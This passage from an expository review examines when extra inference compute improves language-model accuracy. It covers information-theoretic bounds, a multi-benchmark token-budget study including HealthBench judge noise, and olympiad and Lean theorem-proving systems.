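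The theorem allows this because mutual information does not account for the computation needed to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. In the standard theory, the encrypted text holds as much information as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work out one from the other. A real reader learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to the predictions an observer can compute. Decryption increases usable information, which therefore does not satisfy the data-processing inequality.

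Mathematics is the clearest case because, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. The answer to a well-posed problem follows from the question, so H is zero, the right-hand side of the second formula is negative, and the bound allows any accuracy up to 100%. Extra compute still may not help. A decrypted message also follows from the encrypted text and the public key, but finding it may take more reasoning than is feasible.

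Even a fact that a model almost never states can be compute-limited. If a model gives the correct birthday a probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 99% evenly over the other 364 dates, a single answer is wrong 99% of the time. But in 10,000 samples the correct date would appear about 100 times and each of the others about 27 times, so a vote would recover a fact the model already contained. The vote works only because the correct date is more likely than any single wrong date.

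### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce at once

The theorem doesn't indicate how much a model has stored, and nobody can read I directly off a trained model. But experiments can show that a model recalls some stored facts only after reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The test used two sets of short factual questions, most of which need no chain of inference. Reasoning raised coverage, measured over up to 100 attempts, for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

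The theorem limits the answer that a system returns but not coverage, which lucky guesses can raise. Gekhman and colleagues made lucky guesses less likely in one of their two question sets by choosing types of question with many possible answers. Single-attempt accuracy also rose, which guessing across many attempts cannot explain.

They traced the gain to two mechanisms, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the first, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, so the benefit came partly from the number of tokens. Each extra token gives the network another pass to compute, even if the text means nothing. On SimpleQA-Verified,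 however, coverage improved only up to about 2,048 filler tokens and declined at 4,096 and beyond, and filler never matched real reasoning.

The second mechanism is recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model as a list. The list helped more than meaningless text of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but named the right one when given its own list of earlier kings.

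Recall of this kind can also mislead the model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces whose recalled facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Differences in question difficulty explain part of this gap, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared traces for the same question. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which allows information to be lost at every step from the model to the final answer.

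Training affects how much of its stored knowledge a model can recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that prompting models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics, which suggests that the models were not already reasoning well about what they knew. Ma and Hewitt then used questions from the TriviaQA quiz set to train models to reason over stored knowledge. Performance rose by 9.9% on TriviaQA, 4.2% on a second set of factual questions and only 0.6% on SimpleQA. The models may have lacked most of the facts SimpleQA tests, or the training may not have carried over to those questions.

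The same ambiguity affects any compute curve for factual questions. The theorem implies that what the model has stored limits its accuracy, but it does not give that limit or the number of tokens needed to reach it, so a flat curve may still lie below the limit. A rising curve doesn't contradict the theorem. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with minimal reasoning to 41.4% with a few hundred tokens, and they attribute such gains to facts the model already held.

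### Answers that follow from other facts

Many questions that look like tests of memory also require some inference. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as A = f(c, K), where K is the background knowledge and f is the reasoning that combines it with the question. One example asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model that has never seen this question answered may still know that Picasso died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year. The answer is not arbitrary under the definition, because other facts determine it. Extra compute can help the model combine those facts, but reasoning has nothing to combine if the model knows neither date.

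Another of their questions is who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. To answer, the model has to know that she was born in 1961, do two steps of arithmetic to reach 1968, and know who was prime minister that year. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated only the hypothetical birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it finished the calculation and correctly answered Harold Wilson. If the budget had been capped at 256 tokens, the error would have looked like a gap in knowledge.

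### Tools and feedback that bring in new information

The proof assumes that the model is the only source of information. If the system can also consult an outside source O, such as a search engine, the ceiling becomes I(A; (M, O) | c), which can be much higher. The system can then use extra compute to search and read more. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini hard questions that normally require web research, more compute improved its accuracy with a search tool but not without one. A calculator, by contrast, adds no information about the answer to a sum, since the sum already determines it, but it saves the model computation.

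Feedback on answers is also outside information. Suppose a model knows nothing about a birthday but learns after each guess whether it was right. If it tries a new date each time, it finds the answer after 183 guesses on average. If it can instead ask whether the birthday falls within a chosen half of the remaining dates, it needs at most nine questions. A verifier can therefore supply a fact that the model lacks, if the verifier has access to that fact. A second language model acting as the verifier can do this only if its own training included the fact, and repeated calls to the same model do not raise the ceiling.

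## Experiments that apply one protocol to several domains

To measure how much the kind of task matters, an experiment has to keep everything else the same, including the models, the budget rules, the number of answers allowed and the criterion for success. Comparisons between separate studies don't do this. If one study allows unlimited attempts at each mathematics question and another allows one answer to each medical question, the difference between their compute curves may come from the number of attempts rather than the subject.

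McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks using the same procedure. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Judge | Cap in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Carry out jobs on a command line | 86 | Unit tests | 10 million |
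| SWE-Bench Pro | Change the code of real software projects | 100 | Unit tests | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | A program | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 100 | A language model | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Reply to medical conversations | 100 | A language model using physicians' criteria | 10 million |

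The study also reuses earlier AISI runs on two cybersecurity benchmarks, capped at 50 million and 100 million tokens. Most models were still improving when they reached the cap.

### How a run works

Each model made ten runs at every task. After submitting an answer, the model receives a prompt to refine it or try a different approach, and it may submit up to 999 times per run. It can use a command line and Python on the first three benchmarks in the table, but has no tools on the last two. When the record of a run grows past 130,000 tokens, the model replaces the earlier steps with a summary so that the run can continue beyond its context window.

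Five of the ten runs gave the model no feedback beyond confirming that its answer had been saved. The other five gave oracle feedback, telling the model whether each answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, a small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, stopped a run once three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

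Each run's score is that of its best submission, even when the model received no feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback on only their first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it.

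### From the usual budget to the cap

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the score rose between the budget used in published evaluations and their own cap. The table below shows the gain averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions, with the spread across models. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
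|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are very uneven across models. On FrontierMath the spread is nearly as large as the gain, and 11.7 points on a set of 12 problems is about one and a half problems. Part of the spread is related to the models' age. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest, levelled off early on FrontierMath, while the later models generally kept improving at larger budgets.

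To see where newer models do better, McFadyen and colleagues counted the tasks that each model solved in at least two runs. Newer models solved more such tasks on every benchmark, with the largest increase on FrontierMath, and solved them more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on the two software benchmarks and HealthBench, but not detectably fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So on hard mathematics, newer models mostly use large token budgets to solve problems that older models never solve, and a fixed cap would lower their performance more.

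On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens are almost equivalent to extra submissions, because the model has no tools and the limit on reasoning applies to each call. After the first few calls, a larger budget allows only further reasoning between submissions. The gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without.

### Why software looked insensitive

The gains on the software benchmarks are small largely because the measurement starts close to the token cap. Public evaluations of TerminalBench give each task a time limit of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by checking how many their own runs had used when the time would have run out. This gave a range of about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and they measured the gain from the upper end, which is less than half a doubling below the cap of 10 million. All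 six models were still improving at the cap, and at the measured rate a tenfold increase in tokens would add about 9 points, not far below the gain on FrontierMath. That rate is rough because it comes from a short stretch of the curve.

Usual budgets for SWE-Bench Pro also range widely, from about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens, because its public evaluations allow from 50 to 250 steps. Its curve is almost flat above 16 million tokens.

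AISI's later post reports a much larger gain on the same two benchmarks, about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It reports about 22% for "maths and academic tasks". It is unclear from the post whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The 22% can hardly be in points, because neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam gained more than 12 points on average over a range of budgets at least as wide. If the 25% is also relative, scores that ended at roughly two thirds must have started near 53%, a gain of about 13 points. That is ten times the gain on TerminalBench in the table above and more than forty times the gain on SWE-Bench Pro.

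How much software engineering depends on inference compute therefore varies with the token budget. A cap of 1 million tokens would lower these scores considerably, while a cap of 16 million would barely affect SWE-Bench Pro. Testers also usually give software agents large budgets and chat-style questions very small ones, so comparing gains above the usual budget partly compares testers' habits.

HealthBench is different because its measurement starts at only 16,000 tokens. The curve stays flat as the token count rises by almost three orders of magnitude, so a high starting point cannot explain the lack of growth.

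### Resubmission, feedback and separate attempts

The same runs also show what kind of extra compute helps. The first two columns of figures below give the rise from the first submission to the best one, in percentage points. The last two compare one run allowed the whole cap with ten runs each allowed a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any run solves it.

| Benchmark | Resubmitting, no feedback | Resubmitting, oracle feedback | One run | Ten shorter runs |
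|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Oracle feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and, less strongly, on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model cannot run anything to test an answer, but with feedback it can rule out wrong answers one by one. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the gain on that exam, while three or four submissions were enough on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, models needed 5 submissions with feedback and up to 14 without it.

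Most runs stopped well before they ran out of tokens. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on four of the benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. The exception was TerminalBench, where 34% of runs used up the budget. On HealthBench, no run without feedback reached the cap of 10 million tokens, so a flat curve there shows only that these models, under this prompt, soon stopped submitting new answers. It does not show that millions of tokens of further work would be useless.

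The same early stopping affects the comparison between one run and ten. Although both have the same total budget, a single run on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam leaves most of it unused, while ten runs start afresh ten times and probably use several times as many tokens. The large benefit of separate attempts on these two benchmarks may therefore come partly from using more compute and partly from using it in parallel.

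On the other three benchmarks, ten short runs overtook one long run only at much larger budgets: about 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The crossover came at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. An agent that needs a million tokens to set up a calculation and correct its mistakes cannot finish in any of ten attempts of 300,000 tokens each. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the cap.

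### How HealthBench can gain nothing from tokens and much from ten attempts

HealthBench scores rise 0.3 points with a budget more than 600 times larger, but about 14 points with resubmission and 28 with ten separate runs. These results are compatible, partly because they use different scores. The compute curve averages the share of the physicians' points that a reply earns. The other two analyses require a pass or a fail, so McFadyen and colleagues set the passing score at 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores. A reply that improves from 0.36 to 0.40 adds only 4 points to its question's score on the compute curve, but changes from a fail to a pass in the other analyses. Because the passing score is the median, about half of single runs pass by construction.

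Timing probably matters too. Replies to medical conversations are short and involve no tool calls, so a few submissions may well fit into the first 16,000 tokens. Models got 90% of the gain from resubmitting by their third submission, so much of that gain would come before the token comparison begins.

A run that continues from its own first reply tends to repeat it, whereas a fresh run may mention a symptom or warning that the first one left out. The best of ten fresh replies is therefore likely to be better than a typical one. The judge here had criteria that physicians wrote for that specific conversation, but a patient or doctor would have to recognise the best reply without them.

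The judge's errors may account for some of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues rescored a sample of replies with two stronger models. Where those two agreed, GPT-4o-mini's scores differed from theirs by a standard deviation of 0.24, with errors in both directions about equally often. They argue that such noise cancels out over many replies, which is true of an average. But ten attempts count as a success if even one passes, so a score that is too low on one reply doesn't offset a score that is too high on another. If a reply deserves 0.30 and the pass mark is 0.38, normally distributed errors of that size would let it pass about 37% of the time. If ten equally good replies received independent errors, the chance that at least one passed would be 99%. The real effect of the errors must be smaller, because they cluster on particular questions, but the 28-point gain is still likely to be too high.

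Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, are a much smaller concern on Humanity's Last Exam, where answers are short and McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions. In the sample they checked, the judge accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. False acceptances at that rate could add at most about half a point over ten attempts, while the measured gain was 19 points.

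### What a shared protocol leaves open

Because the models and procedure were the same throughout, they can't explain the differences between benchmarks. But the five benchmarks differ in more than subject. A program judges the answers on the three benchmarks with tools, and a language model judges them on the two without. It is therefore impossible to tell whether longer runs help on FrontierMath because it is mathematics, because the model can run code, or because a program checks the result. Giving the same models the same questions with and without tools would separate the first two explanations. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that whether a task lets a model search, test and revise matters more than its subject.

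One fixed set-up also favours some tasks over others. The prompt, the tools and the rule that ends repetitive runs are the same for every task, and a system built for medical questions, such as one that could look up guidelines, might keep improving where this one stopped. The flat HealthBench curve is therefore evidence about these models in this set-up, but only weak evidence about medicine. The FrontierMath result rests on a small number of problems from the public part of the benchmark, and some of them may have been in newer models' training data.

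### Difficulty within one kind of task

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an older study from Microsoft Research, varied difficulty within a domain, which the AISI experiment could not do. It tested four conventional models, such as GPT-4o, and five reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, all well behind current systems. The eight tasks included competition mathematics, GPQA science questions, calendar planning, mazes, spatial reasoning and two classic hard problems from computer science. In 3SAT, the model must find an assignment of true and false that satisfies a long list of conditions. In the travelling salesman problem, it must find the shortest route through a set of points.

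Balachandran and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on every task, but by different amounts. They sampled five answers per question and compared the best reasoning model's average accuracy with the share of questions the weakest model got right at least once in five tries. The two differed by only 3.5 points on GPQA and 5.5 on spatial reasoning. The gap was large on 3SAT, the travelling salesman problem and competition mathematics, so five tries by a weak model could not replace a model that reasons at length.

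The gaps may be narrow largely because both tasks are multiple choice. On GPQA, random guessing would reach 76% coverage in five tries.

Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o far more compute on two sets of 100 travelling salesman problems, one easy and one hard. The model made either up to 256 independent attempts or up to 32 sequential ones. After each mistake in the sequential attempts, a second copy of the model, which had seen the right answer, gave feedback without revealing the solution. Accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on the easy set but did not improve significantly on the hard set.

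A program can easily check routes by adding up their lengths and keeping the shortest, but this did not help on the hard set because GPT-4o practically never produced the best route.

On the 2025 AIME, GPT-4o's coverage rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Independent attempts did better than sequential ones there, but sequential attempts did better on the easy routes. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's comments helped more on the routes because it could find the flaw in a short route more easily than in a mathematical argument.

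Reasoning models also responded to rising difficulty differently across tasks. In calendar planning, they used more tokens as the constraints tightened and kept much of their accuracy. On the travelling salesman problem, their token use stopped growing at about the sixth difficulty level while accuracy dropped quickly. A model that stops using more tokens as problems get harder will show a flat compute curve on the harder problems, even with plenty of budget left. Higher token use also did not guarantee higher accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their accuracies were within 3 points of each other.

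### One small model on mathematics, code and facts

Neither study includes closed-book questions about simple facts. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison, though its main subject is a training method. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes answers and learns to give each next token the probability that a stronger teacher model would give it. Ge and colleagues measured coverage before and after training at different budgets, up to 1,024 attempts per question. They tested one of their student models, the very small open model Qwen3-1.7B, in all three domains.

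The table gives its average coverage over four test sets per domain. The mathematics sets come from AIME and AMC, two similar American contests. The code sets contain short programming tasks with unit tests, and the factual sets contain 200 closed-book questions each. A different teacher trained the model for each domain.

| Domain | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts | Gain from 1 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
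| Mathematics, before training | 19.8% | 38.4% | 60.8% | 41 points |
| Code, before training | 36.6% | 44.9% | 51.7% | 15 points |
| Facts, before training | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.2% | 15 points |
| Mathematics, after training | 47.3% | 65.8% | 77.9% | 31 points |
| Code, after training | 42.7% | 59.1% | 68.9% | 26 points |
| Facts, after training | 10.5% | 19.0% | 30.4% | 20 points |

Before training, the mathematics curve was by far the steepest, and extra attempts helped no more on code than on factual questions. So tasks whose answers a program can check did not always gain more from extra attempts. The gain on code is more useful, though, because good unit tests can pick out the working programs, while picking the right fact out of 128 answers requires already knowing it or looking it up.

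The same number of attempts could use different amounts of compute in different domains. A mathematics answer could run to more than 31,000 tokens and an answer to a factual question to about 4,000, while the prompts for two of the four code sets called for only the finished program. The mathematics curve may be steeper partly because each attempt involved longer reasoning.

After training, the gain from extra attempts fell by 10 points in mathematics, largely because the model solved many more problems at the first try, and rose by 11 points in code. The difference between the two gains shrank from 26 points to 4. On MBPP+, one of the code sets, the trained model scored only 2 points higher than the untrained one with a single attempt, but 19 points higher with 512. How steeply a domain's curve rises therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

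Training can also flatten the curve at high numbers of attempts. Single-attempt accuracy rose in all eight student-teacher pairings that Ge and colleagues tested, but in three of the four mathematics pairings, coverage at 1,024 attempts fell by 2.5 to 7.9 points. The two measures moved in opposite directions because they are sensitive to changes on different problems. If the model already solved a problem one time in five, improving on it raises single-attempt accuracy but adds almost nothing at 1,024 attempts, where coverage of that problem was already complete. A small loss on a problem it solved one time in a thousand barely changes single-attempt accuracy but removes a large part of the coverage at 1,024.

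## Experiments in competition mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming

In these three domains, the problem statement contains everything a solver needs apart from standard theory, and there is a definite way to tell a right solution from a wrong one. These are the conditions in which theory expects extra inference compute to help most, but the verifier takes four quite different forms:

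- In AIME, the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Only the examiner has the key, so a solver with several candidate answers has to vote or ask a judge.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for full written proofs. Human experts or a language model must read the whole argument, and both can miss a gap.
- In formal proof, the solver writes in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The solver can run this check as often as it likes.
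- At a programming contest such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the examiner runs each submitted program against hidden tests and awards points according to which ones it passes.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the theorem it was meant to express. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran a Lean prover on a public collection of research conjectures and found short disproofs of several. The Poincaré conjecture is true, but the prover disproved its formal version, which lacked a necessary condition.

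### Reasoning length on AIME problems

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the open Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 2024 AIME. It capped the length of a single answer at many different values to find which combination of model and length gave the best accuracy for a given amount of compute. Reasoning beyond 10,000 tokens was worthwhile only for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For smaller models, switching to a larger one used the compute better than reasoning for longer. The threshold was also 14 billion parameters when the models made repeated attempts with a perfect verifier. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion.

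Their way of counting compute matters for an inference cap. For each new token, a standard model looks back over all the earlier ones, so this part of the work grows with the square of the answer's length. Leaving out the prompt, N attempts of L tokens each cost roughly

cost ≈ 2·N·P·L + c·N·L²,

where P is the number of parameters in use and c depends on the model and the hardware. One attempt of 100,000 tokens and ten attempts of 10,000 tokens have the same first term, but the second term is ten times larger for the single long attempt. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that the work of looking back exceeds the rest by a factor of 10 to 1,000 once an answer passes about 4,000 tokens. A cap on total tokens can therefore treat two runs as equal when one uses nearly ten times as much compute as the other. The difference is smaller for models that look back at only a selection of earlier tokens.

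Longer reasoning is not always more accurate. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* compared short and long reasoning by the same model on the same problems, using eight open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the GPQA science questions. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time with long reasoning and 22% with short. On easy problems, it was right 63% of the time with long reasoning and 75% with short. DeepSeek R1 did worse with long reasoning on both, scoring 48% with long reasoning and 61% with short on the hard problems. But the models chose these lengths themselves, and an answer may be long because the model was already struggling, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger budget would have hurt R1.

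The same study did vary the budget directly with beam search, which keeps only the N most probable partial answers at each step. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as N grew, and for R1 and another model it fell sharply once N exceeded 2. Beam search selects text to which the model assigns high probability, and on these problems probability was a poor guide to correctness.

### Written olympiad proofs

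Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, compared three ways of using compute on the 2025 IMO with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model well behind current ones. The model wrote one answer of up to 32,000 tokens, generated up to 30 answers in parallel for a vote, or revised its answer up to 10 times. Human experts graded the proofs and accepted only complete ones. On three problems of medium difficulty, with five trials each, all three methods helped at first and then levelled off.

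Beyond 15 parallel answers, voting made the results worse. The cause was problem 3, where the correct answer was 4 but the model more often gave 2. If a model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a majority vote is right 32% of the time with five attempts and only 21% with 15.

Combining parallel answers with revision worked better. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five solutions, and a judge picked the best one for the next round to build on. Over all six problems, this method solved 60% of trials with Gemini itself as the judge and 70% with a human expert. A single answer solved 27%, and repeated revision solved 53%. Voting solved 48%, excluding problem 2, which has no final answer to vote on. With 30 trials per method, the human judge's advantage was only three trials, which is weak evidence that a better judge helps. The experiment probably understates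 what parallel attempts can do, because Yu and colleagues used a sampling setting that makes a model's answers very similar.

Grading written proofs also takes compute. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) notes that many olympiad solutions reach the correct final answer despite hidden gaps, unjustified steps or missing cases. Its model was therefore trained using a second model that grades the whole argument, which takes more compute than comparing answers and is easier to fool. When the trained model solves a new problem, it writes a solution, looks for gaps and rewrites the proof.

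### How a Lean prover works

A user of Lean builds a proof with commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with one or more simpler goals, and Lean then displays what remains to be proved or reports an error. A language model can write a whole proof at once and submit it, but the strongest systems use Lean's responses along the way. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes the following procedure:

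1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, divided into lemmas (intermediate results).
2. A second model translates this into a Lean sketch. The sketch states every lemma formally, leaves a placeholder where each lemma's proof should go, and derives the theorem from the lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem really follows from them.
3. A prover model tries to prove or disprove each lemma. It can submit pieces to Lean, search Lean's library of known theorems and run Python. When Lean reports an error, the prover repairs its proof.
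4. If the prover disproves a lemma, the system goes back to step 2 for a better sketch. If it can neither prove nor disprove the lemma, the system applies the whole procedure to that lemma and splits it further.
5. The search ends when every lemma has a proof or the system reaches its maximum depth.

Once Lean accepts a lemma, the system never has to prove it again. This avoids much of the compute that a system wastes when it checks a long task only at the end.

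Google DeepMind's AlphaProof builds proofs one tactic at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a fairly small network that takes the current goals as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising branches further. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to prove all of them.

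### How success rises with the search budget

Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's results at four budgets, measured in time on a Google AI chip (TPU). The test sets are miniF2F (high-school competition problems), past non-geometry IMO problems, and problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. At the two larger budgets, the system also trains on the problem itself.

| Average budget per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
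|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's success rate on the two harder sets rose by 10 to 12 percentage points as the compute budget grew 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, or a little over 4 points per tenfold increase. From 12 hours to 500 days, it rose by another 15 to 17 points, or about 5 per tenfold increase. The curve is close to log-linear over more than five orders of magnitude, though the method changes partway. Results were much less even across subjects. At the end of training on the IMO set, AlphaProof solved 76% of the number theory problems, 73% of the algebra and 20% of the combinatorics.

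Plain resampling gains less. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports results on miniF2F for provers that write complete proofs independently and check each one with Lean. Its own 4-billion-parameter model went from solving 86.1% of the problems with 32 attempts per problem to 89.8% with 2,048. The much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 went from 82.4% with 32 to 88.9% with 8,192. In both cases, a tenfold increase in attempts solved only about a sixth of the remaining problems. Lean correctly identifies every valid proof, so the slow growth comes from how rarely the models write one for the problems still unsolved.

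Repairing proofs can be far cheaper than restarting. *Seed-Prover* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Seed-Prover 1.5, reports that the system proved problem 2 of the 2022 IMO with the equivalent of 64 to 256 complete proofs when it could revise them using Lean's error messages. Without revision, it needed 8,192, which is 32 to 128 times as many. The system has three settings:

| Setting | Procedure | IMO problems it proved |
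|---|---|---|
| Light, 1–2 hours | 8 to 16 attempts, each revised 8 to 16 times | 2022 P2 |
| Medium | Also applies the light procedure to hard lemmas that the main attempt failed to prove | 2003 P6, 2020 P5, 2024 P1, 2025 P5 |
| Heavy, days | Also starts from about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, proves what it can, and uses the best few hundred results as lemmas | 2017 P2, 2025 P3, 2025 P4 |

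Problems that are harder for people do not always need more compute from a prover. On a scale of olympiad difficulty, the problem in the light row is rated 15, while 2024 P1, in the medium row, is rated only 5.

The same pattern appears in the dollar costs of commercial systems. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. Aleph Prover solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with a limit of $400 and 668 with a limit of $1,400. Its average spending rose only from $23 to $54 and then $68, because it solved most problems long before reaching the limit. Lowering the limit from $1,400 to $100 would save two thirds of the money but lose a quarter of the solved problems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) adds that the results at the two higher limits came from two and three passes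 over the problems, so the three figures do not come from a single run stopped at different points.

Newer models need less compute for the same result. Seed-Prover 1.5's prover, working alone with 64 rounds of at most 64,000 tokens each, solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems. Its predecessor solved 331 in its medium setting, using 18 GPU-days per problem. With the full procedure of sketches and lemmas, at 10 GPU-days per problem, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of the Putnam problems but only 33% of FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

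Less than a year later, Moalla and colleagues solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Their system, h1, leaves the choice of lemmas and search strategy to the model, which edits a Lean file, receives Lean's response after each edit, and submits the proof when it judges it finished. If the submission fails, a language model condenses the record into a summary of progress and lessons, and work continues until a proof succeeds or the budget runs out. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 66 of 100 formalised research conjectures with known answers under a cap of $25 per problem, and 73 under a cap of $150. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 66 under a cap below $9 and eventually solved 78. Dollars are only a rough measure of compute, since prices differ between models.

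FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam and a time limit of four hours. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 11 theorems within the limit and 14 without it, and the cost per solved theorem rose from about $9 to $26. With Claude Opus 4.7, removing the limit raised the number of theorems proved from 8 to 9 and the cost per solved theorem from $18 to $44.

### Using the checker during an attempt

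Lean can check only the finished proof or give the model feedback as it works, and the results differ greatly. In *ProofEvolve* (2026), GPT-5.5 made 16 independent proof attempts on each problem in a subset of PutnamBench and solved 10% of the problems. In h1, the same model had Lean's feedback as it worked and solved 670 of the 672 problems with a single run on each. This contrast overstates the effect of feedback because the problem sets and budgets also differ.

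Moalla and colleagues also ran better-controlled comparisons. With Gemini 3 Flash and a cap of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems. Another simple system, which rewrites the complete proof after each round of feedback, solved 18. Without its tools for searching the library, testing fragments and inspecting goals, h1 solved 49, though it still saw Lean's response to every edit. Restoring any one search tool, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the loss.

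The number of attempts is a poor measure of compute in this field because systems use feedback differently. One attempt can mean a single written proof, a proof plan with up to 16 revisions, or 50 rounds of repair.

How the system divides its compute also matters. With Gemini 3.1 Pro set to low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the 100 Putnam problems at $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each. High effort used more compute per step but less in total, because the model submitted far fewer faulty proofs to Lean.

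h1 also did best with a working record of intermediate length. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 50 Putnam problems when it condensed its record after every turn (a block of reasoning and a tool call), 72 when it condensed after ten turns, and 60 after 200. Condensing too often discards useful work, while a very long record seems to make the model less effective, even though rereading it takes little compute.

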